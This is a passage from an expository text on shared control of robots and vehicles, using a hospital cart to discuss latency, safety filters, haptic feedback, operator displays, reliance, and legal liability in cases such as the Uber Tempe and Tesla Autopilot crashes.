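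The decline can also be abrupt. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, replaced the person with an automatic lane-keeper to keep differences in human reaction times from affecting the results. The lane-keeper drove a simulated car at 30 km/h using a delayed camera picture. It completed every route at a delay of 150 milliseconds but fewer than half at 225, and an added delay in the steering commands made its performance worse. A person can look ahead and slow down, so the threshold doesn't apply directly to human drivers. But success at 150 milliseconds is evidently weak evidence of success at 225, so the supervisor should measure the delay and slow the robot before the delay reaches a limit that has been tested.

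Correcting the picture helps to some extent. *Case for Vehicle-Edge Collaborative Multi-Sensor Data Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports a method that adjusts the distances to cars and pedestrians for the data's travel time, which cut the median distance error by about 35–45%.

Delay between the filter and the brakes affects the proof. Kiss and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 20 m/s, 105 m behind one travelling at 14 m/s, with commands that took 1.2 seconds to have an effect. A filter that ignored the delay reacted too late, letting the car get too close and then commanding more braking than the limit allowed. A second filter used the commands already sent to predict the car's state 1.2 seconds later, and applied the barrier condition to that state. It kept the car within both the distance and braking limits.

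The prediction depends on an accurate delay estimate. With the filter set for a delay of 0.6 seconds instead of the actual 1.2, the car again got too close. Adding a reserve that grows near the boundary solved this, at least in simulation. The proof also doesn't cover the first 1.2 seconds, because the filter cannot change commands already sent. A handover over a slow link has a similar unprotected period at the start, which is another reason to stop the cart before handing over.

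### Building an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence and assumptions for each. For the porter's cart, the overall claim might be that it causes at most one collision with a person per 10,000 hours in the hospital's corridors. The table shows what its parts could look like.

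| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops the cart for a standing person if its assumptions hold | Mathematical proof, and tests that the software matches it | A calculation that finishes too late |
| Measured distances are correct to within 5 cm | Scanner tests with dark, shiny and transparent objects | A glass door |
| The brakes act within 0.3 seconds and deliver at least 0.8 m/s² | Tests with a full load on a wet floor | Worn brakes |
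| The cart slows or stops if the scanner or the filter fails | Tests with deliberately introduced faults | A fault that the self-test doesn't find |
| False stops are rare and don't injure anyone | Records from a trial in the hospital | Somebody walking close behind |
| Porters remain careful | Records over many months | Reliance that develops after the trial |

The proof supports only the first row, and the second and third rows determine the numbers used in it. Together, these allowances raise the cart's stopping distance from 1.125 m to 1.91 m. The guarantee still holds despite these imperfections, but the porter will notice that the filter has to act much earlier.

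The cart can check some of these assumptions during use. For example, it can measure its deceleration every time it brakes hard and lower its top speed if the deceleration falls below 0.8 m/s².

For series autonomy, the safety case also needs claims about the order, the map and the closed areas, because no porter is there to notice a mistake. For interleaved autonomy, it needs claims about each kind of transfer of control, for example that the joystick is centred and that the cart stops if nobody accepts control.

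Standards differ in how far they allow a runtime supervisor to count as evidence. Aviation is the most explicit, with ASTM F3269 giving a standard practice for using runtime assurance to keep complex aircraft functions within safe bounds. ISO 3691-4 in effect allows the same for driverless trucks, because its required performance level applies to the function that detects people and stops the truck, not to the software that plans the route.

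For cars, ISO 26262 allows a developer to divide a strict safety requirement between sufficiently independent parts, so a simple monitor can meet much of the requirement in place of a complicated planner. UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision, requires an assurance case, and a monitor can be part of that argument. The US braking rule requires cars to have automatic brakes but does not treat them as evidence that a chauffeur system is safe.

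The guarded cart fits none of these well. It isn't an aircraft or a road vehicle, and it isn't really a driverless truck while the porter holds the lever. Its manufacturer can borrow the methods, but would probably have to make its own case for what rates of missed dangers and false stops are acceptable.

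## What does the operator need to see and feel?

A nurse who taps "ward 4" looks at the cart's screen for a few seconds and needs to know what the cart is about to do. An operator in the control room may watch for half a minute and needs to know who is driving. A porter with one hand on the lever hardly looks at a screen at all, but needs to know why the cart isn't following the lever.

### Orders and stops

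Only the nurse can notice a feasible order given by mistake, so the screen should repeat the order in words the nurse can compare with what they wanted, such as "Meal trolley to ward 4, arriving 12:10" rather than "Order accepted". This is even more important for typed orders. If a nurse asks the cart to take samples to "whoever is on duty in the lab", the language model has to choose a person, and the nurse can correct a wrong choice only if the screen shows the name before the cart leaves.

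Asking nurses to confirm every order would probably not help for long, because a nurse who has confirmed 200 correct orders will tap the button without reading. The cart could ask only about unusual orders, such as a meal trolley at midnight.

Someone watching several carts mainly needs to know why one has stopped. They can ignore a stop for a visitor, but a bed blocking the corridor needs an operator and a failed scanner needs a technician. If the screen shows only "stopped", they have to work out the cause from the camera picture. The Machinery Regulation entitles them to complete and accurate information, but a message for every stop would make the important ones easy to miss. Ten carts that each stop for somebody twice in a four-minute trip would produce 300 messages an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Reporting a stop only after it has lasted 20 seconds would remove most of these messages.

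The display also has to distinguish old data from new. If a cart loses its connection in a lift and the map keeps moving its symbol along the planned route, the operator may mistake its predicted position for a measured one. Turning the symbol grey and showing the time of the last report avoids this.

### When the operator is wrong about who is driving

*Mode confusion* is when the operator thinks the machine is in one mode but it is in another. It is the main danger for the operator's interface in interleaved autonomy, because the same action or inaction has different effects depending on whether the operator or the software is in control. An operator who lets go of the joystick, thinking the software has taken over, may leave the cart standing in the emergency department's doorway.

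On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was coming in to land at San Francisco when the pilot flying moved the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD. The autothrottle normally keeps the aircraft at a set speed, but in HOLD it does not control speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had switched off automatic speed control unintentionally and that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots, below its target of 137, and hit the sea wall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

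A correct label is not enough. The pilots' display showed the word "HOLD", but it was small, the pilots had many other things to look at, and they had to remember what the autothrottle does in that mode to understand it. A cart's screen should therefore show the consequence as well as the mode. "You are driving: the cart stops if you let go" is harder to misread than "MANUAL".

A non-visual signal also helps. In a 1999 flight-simulator study, Sklar and Sarter compared visual signals, vibration on the skin and both together as signs that an automatic system had changed mode unexpectedly. Pilots given vibration, with or without the visual signal, noticed more of the changes and responded faster, and the vibration didn't disturb their visual tasks. The takeover warning in the UN rules for automated lane keeping also includes a vibration or similar signal.

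This suggests giving the operator in the control room several signals at once: a coloured border around the camera picture, a vibration when control changes hands, and a joystick that is stiff while the software drives and loose while the operator does. In the pilots' exchange that Pratt described, the reply to "You have control" matters because it shows that the other pilot has noticed the handover. On the cart, the operator shows this by deliberately pressing a button.

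### Twenty drivers and 35 barrels

In parallel autonomy, a filter may pass one command unchanged and alter the next. A porter who pushes the lever fully forward and gets 0.67 m/s can't tell whether the filter has slowed the cart or the battery is low. The display should show that the cart has changed the command and what it has detected, for example with separate marks for the commanded speed and the wheel speed, and an outline around the obstacle.

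An early experiment tested such a display together with the correction itself. *The intelligent copilot* (Anderson, Karumanchi and colleagues, 2013) described a system that keeps a vehicle within safe limits without making it follow a planned path. *Constraint-Based Navigation for Safe, Shared Control of Ground Vehicles* (Anderson, 2013) reports the user study in full. Twenty people aged 20 to 51 steered a utility vehicle by remote control across a field with 35 barrels. They sat inside a building and watched a camera picture that arrived half a second late and froze at random for up to two seconds. The vehicle had a laser scanner and a computer that took a larger share of the steering as the predicted danger grew. While driving, the participants also had to press a button whenever a box on the screen turned red.

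Each person drove with and without the steering correction, and with and without feedback about it. The feedback was an outline of the safe corridor and two marks showing the driver's steering and the vehicle's actual steering. When the correction was on, the feedback also included a torque in the steering wheel. The participants made 1,200 runs, of which 960 counted. The table shows the effect of the correction, averaged over runs with and without feedback.

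| Measure | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per run | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Average speed | 1.36 m/s | 1.72 m/s |
| Time to cross the field | 47.0 s | 35.4 s |
| Reaction time in the button task | 0.78 s | 0.69 s |
| Wrong button presses per run | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The thesis's headline figure, 78% fewer collisions, compares the complete system with unassisted driving.

The drivers hit fewer barrels even though they drove 26% faster. The system controlled only the steering, so they chose the higher speed themselves. Going faster used up part of the added safety. It lengthens the braking distance by about 60%, and Anderson attributes some of the remaining collisions to drivers going too fast for the wheels to turn in time.

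Feedback had much less effect. Collisions fell by 13%, which was not statistically significant, and speed hardly changed. Drivers moved the wheel 9% more, partly because many let the torque turn it for them. Feedback made them feel more comfortable, especially when the correction was off. When the correction was on, adding feedback slightly reduced their confidence that the vehicle would do the right thing. Anderson suspects some drivers took the torque as an order, though it was only meant to inform them. Drivers rated the picture of the corridor as more helpful than the torque, 3.7 against 3.2 out of 5. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the torque was present only when the correction was on, and feedback was less necessary then.

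The drivers also reported 12% more control over the vehicle with the correction on, although in the complete system the computer held 43% of the steering authority on average. Feeling in control seems to depend more on whether the vehicle goes where people want than on how much of the steering they do.

### Ten people and an arm in virtual reality

More recent filters have been tested in smaller user studies. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, ten people used virtual-reality controllers to steer a simulated robot arm and put three coloured cubes into a basket without hitting the surrounding clutter. They made five attempts in each of six conditions, which combined three obstacle settings (no avoidance, a penalty for coming close, and a barrier filter) with goal assistance on or off.

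The paper's abstract reports that participants trusted the assisted version with the barrier more and felt less interference, but the detailed results are weaker. The questionnaire covered workload, control, assistance and safety, but had no separate scale for trust or interference. Goal assistance with the barrier had the best overall score, and control without any help came second. No difference between any two conditions was statistically significant, though with ten participants only a very large difference would have reached significance.

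The improvement in clearance comes from a separate test without people, in which the arm followed fixed paths 40 times. With the barrier, the arm spent less time touching obstacles than with the penalty, and its contacts were shallower but not always fewer. Among moving obstacles, the arm made 2.05 contacts per run with the barrier and 1.55 with the penalty.

The participants' rankings are probably the most useful result for a designer. Some people liked plain control best, while others preferred goal assistance with the barrier. Few chose the versions in between, in which the arm helped towards the goal but could redirect the person's command into an obstacle. Both favourites are fairly predictable, so predictability may matter more to people than the amount of help. Hospital porters might be split in the same way, with some wanting a cart that always follows their commands and others preferring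 one that always prevents collisions.

### How force feedback works

Force feedback lets the operator's hand feel a correction while their eyes stay on the corridor. Suppose the cart's lever contains a small motor, the porter demands 1.2 m/s, and a visitor stands 1.3 m ahead. The system then works as follows:

1. It reads the lever, which commands 1.2 m/s.
2. The barrier filter calculates the nearest speed that its condition allows. With *α* = 2/3 per second, that is 0.67 m/s.
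3. The system subtracts the commanded speed from the allowed one, which gives −0.53 m/s, and multiplies the result by a fixed gain. With a gain of 10 newtons per m/s, the motor pushes the lever back with 5.3 newtons, slightly more than the weight of half a litre of water.
4. The porter feels the push and either gives way or resists it.
5. The cart carries out a command. In a correcting system, this is the filter's 0.67 m/s. In a system that leaves the final decision to the person, it is whatever speed the lever commands after the push.

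If the porter resists and keeps demanding 1.2 m/s, the push grows to 8.7 newtons at 0.8 m and 12 newtons at the 30 cm boundary. The correcting cart is barely moving there, while the other cart continues at 1.2 m/s and hits the visitor.

Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, use the version that leaves the decision to the person, for a drone that the operator steers with a motorised stylus. Their force is

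*F* = *k*(*u*<sub>safe</sub> − *u*<sub>operator</sub>)

where *u*<sub>operator</sub> is the acceleration the operator's command requires, *u*<sub>safe</sub> is the nearest one the filter allows, and *k* is the gain. The filter's result serves only to calculate the force, and the drone always carries out *u*<sub>operator</sub>. The filter's mathematical guarantee therefore no longer applies to the drone, because it depends on carrying out the filter's command.

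A designer might still choose this version because the person may have information the robot lacks. A plastic strip curtain across a hospital corridor looks like a wall to a laser scanner. A cart that corrects the porter's input would not go through the curtain, but a porter who only feels a push from the cart could overcome that push and continue.

Coffey and Pierson, in *Collaborative Teleoperation with Haptic Feedback for Collision-Free Navigation of Ground Robots*, give the same reason for letting the operator overpower the force. Their system combines a push away from the nearest obstacle with a pull towards a safe path around it, so the operator also feels which way to go. Their proof that the robot cannot collide assumes a virtual pilot that follows every force. With a human operator, they demonstrated the system but did not prove that it prevents collisions. The two forces can also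 cancel each other out when the safe path runs between the robot and the obstacle, so feeling no force doesn't always mean that the robot is safe.

The loop between hand and motor creates a second kind of risk. If the lever pushes back hard, the porter may overreact. This changes the command and therefore the force, and the lever can start to swing. Zhang and Tron mention extra conditions that prevent this but leave them out of their learning method for simplicity.

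A system can also combine force and correction. *A Study of Shared-Control with Force Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* (2022) describes a wheeled humanoid robot whose operator feels a force on the torso while the robot corrects its own path. The force starts 25% further from the obstacle than the correction, because otherwise the operator might feel it only after the robot had begun to turn. On the cart, where the filter with *α* = 2/3 first acts at 2.55 m, the force would start at about 3.2 m. At top speed, the porter would feel the push 0.4 seconds before the correction began, which is hardly enough time to react.

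### Forces fitted to one person

People disagree about how early and how hard a lever should push. Zhang and Tron's method lets an operator adjust this by example. The operator flies once with standard settings while the system records the flight. They then watch the recording, feel the forces again and make them stronger or weaker at a few moments, without changing their direction. The system fills in the adjustments between those moments and searches for filter settings that would have produced the forces the operator wanted. It can find separate settings for different kinds of obstacle, such as cars and trees.

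In a simulated flight, the learned settings reduced the mean squared difference between the actual and desired forces by 23%, while a single setting for all obstacles reduced it by 19%. Both figures come from one recorded session. The method has not been tested with a group of participants, so nobody knows yet whether personal settings make people safer or just more comfortable.

In the test with a real drone, the operator asked for a stronger force near one obstacle, a weaker one near another and none near a third, and the learned settings roughly matched this request. The force was the only protection, so the operator had in effect switched off the warning for the third obstacle. On a hospital cart, a porter who finds the push near beds annoying could do the same. A safer design would let the porter adjust only what they feel, while a separate filter with fixed settings still limits the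 speed.

### The arm that a woman moved with her brain

Pratt's example of unnoticed help was the woman with the brain implant, who could not tell when the assistance was on. According to the Toyota Research Institute transcript, she felt responsible for the movement either way. Psychologists call this feeling of causing an action oneself the *sense of agency*.

The published record differs from this account. *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) describes tests with two people with paralysed arms and legs, a 54-year-old woman and a 28-year-old man. They had to pick up cubes of four sizes and place them on a box. The researchers didn't tell them which runs had assistance, but both recognised when it was active and never complained that it interfered with what they wanted to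 do. Pratt may have confused not telling the woman about the assistance with her being unable to notice it.

The success rate was also lower than the 100% Pratt reported. The woman succeeded in 78% of attempts with assistance and 22% without it. She succeeded every time with one size of cube, so Pratt may have been thinking of those attempts. The man, whose electrodes were in a less suitable part of the brain, succeeded in 46% of attempts with assistance and in none without it. Both rated the task's difficulty at just over 4 out of 10 with assistance and about 8 without it.

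The assistance was a blend whose weights depended on distance. Around each cube, the software defined a cone 25 cm long that pointed along a good direction of approach. Outside the cone, the person had full control of the arm's movement. Inside it, their share was

1 / (1 + e<sup>6.9 − 11.6*D*</sup>)

where *D* is 1 at the far end of the cone and 0 at the right position for grasping. The person's share is 99% on entering the cone, 25% halfway in and 0.1% at the cube. They still had to give the command to close the hand, and they got full control back if they steered the arm out of the cone. Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, add that the person's share also rises when their command differs greatly from the machine's, so that they can break away from a wrong guess.

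So the two people accepted a machine that placed the hand almost entirely by itself at the decisive moment. The smooth change in weights may have helped. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reports that abrupt switches between person and robot frustrated users and reduced their sense of agency in earlier studies. But Downey and colleagues did not measure the sense of agency, and their two users had good reason to welcome the help because they could hardly use the arm without it. A porter who can drive the cart well may be less willing to accept a machine that takes over so much of the control.

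### Should the operator notice the help?

Hidden help is meant to let the person concentrate on the task. Anderson's experiment partly supports this, because drivers did about as well with the correction alone as with both correction and feedback. Many said they needed the feedback less as they got to know the system. At the end of the first round, drivers felt more in control with the feedback, but a week later it made hardly any difference to how in control they felt.

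However, all of these drivers knew about the help, because they had received a detailed presentation of how it worked before the first run. The experiment shows that people who know a system well can do without a display of what it is doing, but it didn't include anyone who was unaware of the system.

Other studies favour help that people can perceive. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) compares ordinary assistance with a version that also gives the operator cues about what the robot intends to do. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the version with cues, one preferred ordinary assistance and one wanted no assistance. Seven liked a device that pushed back, and five liked a simple joystick, which they knew from video games. These preferences don't show that the cues improve safety, but operators who understand what the robot is trying to do are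 less likely to work against it.

The main objection to hidden help is that it can keep operators from learning. If a porter drives at a visitor with the lever fully forward and the cart always stops smoothly, the porter never finds out that the command was dangerous. Anderson made this point about the copilot in MIT News' *Mechanical engineers develop an ‘intelligent co-pilot’ for cars* (2012), saying that if you didn't know the system was on, you "would likely just think you're a talented driver". Beginners might overestimate themselves, become less skilled and come to depend on the assistance, while experts might feel restricted.

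The right amount of feedback probably depends on the size of the correction. A cart can slow from 1.5 to 1.4 m/s near a wall silently, because the porter has made no real mistake. If the cart prevents a collision, the porter should feel a clear push and see the reason. This keeps most of the smoothness that Pratt wanted, and people still learn when they have done something dangerous.

### What is known about reliance and lost skill

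The warning about beginners is an opinion, but Anderson's data do show that people change their behaviour when they know a system will correct them. Besides driving faster, they made 41% less steering movement, and they answered the button task sooner but with more mistakes. Anderson suggests that they gave more of their attention to the button task, but calls this explanation tenuous. Assistance is meant to free attention in this way, but if the scanner fails, a driver who is looking at the button has less time to notice.

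In the second and third rounds, drivers who were more confident in the system drove faster, had fewer collisions and steered more calmly. Their confidence may have been a result of the good runs, since it was highest when the correction was on, and the correction itself reduced collisions. These results therefore don't show that designers should simply encourage trust.

The experiment provides little evidence about loss of skill. Drivers got faster with practice in all four conditions, including the unassisted one, so a few weeks with the system did not visibly harm them. Their steering without the correction became slightly rougher over time, but Anderson calls this trend only suggestive and notes that constantly switching conditions may have caused it. Each person made about 30 assisted runs of 35 seconds, or less than 18 minutes of assisted driving, and as many runs without the correction.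 A porter with a guarded cart would get more assisted practice than that on the first morning, and perhaps no unassisted practice.

A proper test would have to follow porters for months, then switch the correction off in a safe place, such as an empty corridor with foam figures standing in for visitors. It would compare these porters with others who had driven without the correction all along. The safety case for the cart depends on the result.

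Until there are such results, a hospital can take some precautions. Pratt's parent on the golf course pushes less as the child learns, and a cart could likewise start with strong forces for new porters and weaken them as the porters' own commands improve, while always enforcing the speed limit. The cart can also record every large correction and show the porter the worst ones at the end of the shift, when there is time to look at them. The hospital could use the same record to check whether porters give more dangerous commands in their sixth month than in their first.

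## Who is responsible when the robot does harm?

When a hospital cart injures a visitor, the nurse, the porter, the operator in the control room, the hospital and the manufacturer could each be held responsible. Pratt's rule of thumb for cars, given in the Toyota Research Institute transcript, is that the maker of a chauffeur system is "100 percent liable", whereas with a guardian the liability is mostly the driver's and only occasionally the manufacturer's. By this rule, the cart's manufacturer would be liable for an accident during a delivery to ward 4, and the porter would be liable for most accidents while using the lever. Pratt did not say how to divide liability when the person and the machine take turns in control.

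The rule is about *liability*, the duty to pay compensation. A criminal court decides whether somebody has committed a crime, and it requires stronger proof. Two fatal crashes on American roads show how far the rule holds. One led to a criminal conviction and the other to a very large award of damages.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat as the human supervisor. Uber had instructed her to watch the road, keep both hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

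The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph (20 m/s) | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
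| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | The software alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | It changes to "bicycle" and predicts that the bicycle will stay out of the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | It changes back to "other" and plans a path around the object |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | It predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | It sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
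| 0.02 s | 39 mph | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches the software off |

Each time its classification of Herzberg changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the test software was driving. Both companies expected the two sets of radars to interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for which system's command took priority. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

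Uber's software limited its own braking to 7 m/s². It also waited one second before braking hard, to avoid doing so for false alarms, and gave Vasquez no signal when the wait began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software did not brake hard even to reduce the impact. The car therefore had no safety supervisor that would brake hard for somebody it recognised late, which left Vasquez as the main safeguard.

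Vasquez spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of the people in its cars and a lack of measures against inattention. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing factors. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two people per car to one. Cameras filmed the remaining person, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times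 with the software driving, and the NTSB notes that people get worse at noticing a system's failures as those failures become rarer.

When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on, and it had put a second person back in the car. Evidently, better safeguards had not been very hard to provide.

The NTSB's finding of "probable cause" does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The decision whether to prosecute Uber went to a different county because the local prosecutors had worked with the company before, as the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) explained. That office found "no basis for criminal liability" and gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

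Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyer had told the judge Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so no court had to decide what it owed them.

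Under Pratt's rule, Uber should have been fully responsible, because its software was driving. The company did pay, but the only person convicted was the one it had employed to supervise. Pratt was thinking of a finished chauffeur that needs nobody in the driver's seat. His rule doesn't cover chauffeurs with a human supervisor, which include most test cars and a hospital cart with a control room.

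### A jury divides the fault

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, so it is neither a chauffeur nor a guardian in Pratt's sense. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo, both of whom were standing beside the SUV.

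Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that blaming the driver had worked in an earlier trial, in which the driver had been drinking. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the victims were bystanders, and their lawyers did not need to show that McGee was careful. They argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let people use it on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. The judge ruled that a reasonable jury could find the design defective.

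In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, and put the total losses at $129 million. USA TODAY's *Tesla loses bid to overturn $243 million Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury then added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. McGee had already settled with the victims separately.

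Pratt's "mostly with the driver" fits the jury's percentages fairly well, but not the damages. Tesla was found a third at fault and ordered to pay almost twice the total losses. Before the trial, the company turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026).

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending on 9 July 2026, when several outside groups filed arguments in support of the company:

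- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), with other business groups, objects to a duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry.
- Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive damages have no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible.
- Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the verdict reversed, or at least the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million.

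The foundation's point about the driver seems weak, because McGee's larger share of the fault does not determine whether Tesla's conduct deserved punishment. The business groups' argument matters more for robots, because if the court accepts it, a manufacturer might not have to install a better system for monitoring the operator's attention as long as its competitors do not install one.

### Duties that the law assigns in advance

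Six years after the crash, the Florida jury decided who was responsible. Britain and Germany have passed laws that assign duties before a self-driving vehicle goes on the road.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. If somebody has to watch, that person is still legally the driver. Vasquez and McGee would both have been drivers under this test. A person protected by a guardian would also be the driver, which agrees with Pratt's rule.

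When a car drives itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a *user-in-charge*. Prosecutors cannot charge this person for the way the car drives, for example if it runs a red light. The user-in-charge must stay fit to drive and must respond to a signal to take over. They lose this protection if they haven't responded by the end of the transition period. A very short transition period would make the protection worthless, given how much time people need to return to driving. The user-in-charge also keeps duties unrelated to driving, such as making sure the car is insured.

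An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle drives safely and legally. The regulator can fine this company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation. Hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies as a result. Journeys without a user-in-charge, such as driverless taxi rides, must also have a *licensed operator*, which has to detect and deal with problems during the trip.

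Compensation follows an earlier act, from 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The British government plans to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, provided each has a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch the vehicle off from outside and approve manoeuvres it proposes, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, and the work resembles Waymo's remote assistance.

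Under German law, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, owes victims compensation up to a fixed limit even if it did nothing wrong. The technical supervisor is liable only for their own mistakes, and the keeper's insurance must cover that liability. A victim can therefore get compensation without first finding out whether the supervisor, the keeper or the software was at fault.

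### What reaches a warehouse or a hospital

Neither law applies to a cart in a hospital corridor or a vehicle in a closed warehouse, because both deal with road traffic. The case of a small delivery robot on the pavement is less clear. British traffic law generally treats the pavement as part of the road, but Parliament had cars, vans and buses in mind.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers all of these machines. It applies from 9 December 2026, and carts marketed before then stay under the 1985 directive. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, and a manufacturer remains liable for defects introduced by its own later updates. A hospital that fits its own driving software to a cart may legally become the cart's manufacturer.

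A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, taking reasonably foreseeable use into account. The cart's maker can't simply blame an inattentive porter if that inattention was foreseeable.

The directive also treats shared fault differently from the Florida court. Suppose a visitor's losses are €100,000, and the cart's defective filter is 33% to blame and the porter's carelessness 67%. In Florida, the manufacturer would owe €33,000, and the visitor would have to get the rest from the porter or the hospital. Under the directive, the visitor can claim the full €100,000 from the manufacturer, which then has to try to recover €67,000 from the hospital. So in Europe, a manufacturer of guardians can't reduce what it owes a bystander by showing that the driver was mostly at fault. The court can reduce the amount if the visitor was careless too.

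The injured visitor still has to prove that the cart was defective, but a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The hospital can't use the directive to claim for a broken bed, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

| Rules | Who answers | Road vehicles | Warehouse and hospital robots | Pavement robots |
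|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Authorised company and licensed operator, with limited duties for the user-in-charge | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Germany's rules on driverless vehicles | Keeper, and the technical supervisor for their own mistakes | Yes | No | Depends on how the authorities class them |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary law of negligence | Anyone who was careless, and usually their employer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

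The Machinery Regulation is not in the table because it does not decide who pays.

In a hospital, the last row of the table will often matter most. If a porter carelessly drives into a visitor, the visitor would normally claim from the hospital, which is responsible for what its staff do at work.

### Who ends up with the blame?

A car's crumple zone folds in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applies the idea to people who have little control over an automated system but are blamed when it fails. Blaming them protects the system's reputation and the company behind it.

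One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel light showed only that the valve had received the command to close.

Series autonomy creates a moral crumple zone if a hospital assigns one person to watch ten carts. If one cart hits a visitor while the supervisor is watching another, the hospital can blame the supervisor, who could not have prevented the collision.

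Interleaved autonomy can leave responsibility unclear when control passes too late. Suppose a cart's software hands control to the operator two seconds before a collision, but the operator needs eight seconds to take over. The operator would formally be driving when the cart hit somebody, despite not having had time to take over.

In parallel autonomy, blaming the porter is more often fair, because the porter chooses where the cart goes and how fast. It is unfair when the filter brakes needlessly and someone walking behind is hurt, and at least partly unfair when the filter fails without a clear warning after the porter has relied on it for months.

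The Tempe crash fits Elish's description only in part. Vasquez had a brake pedal and probably enough time to use it, so her control was not negligible. But Uber had removed most of the other safeguards, and she was the only one to get a criminal record.

### When does a person really have control?

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give a test for this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wrote it mainly with autonomous weapons in mind, but also apply it to self-driving cars. The test has two conditions:

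- *Tracking*: the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
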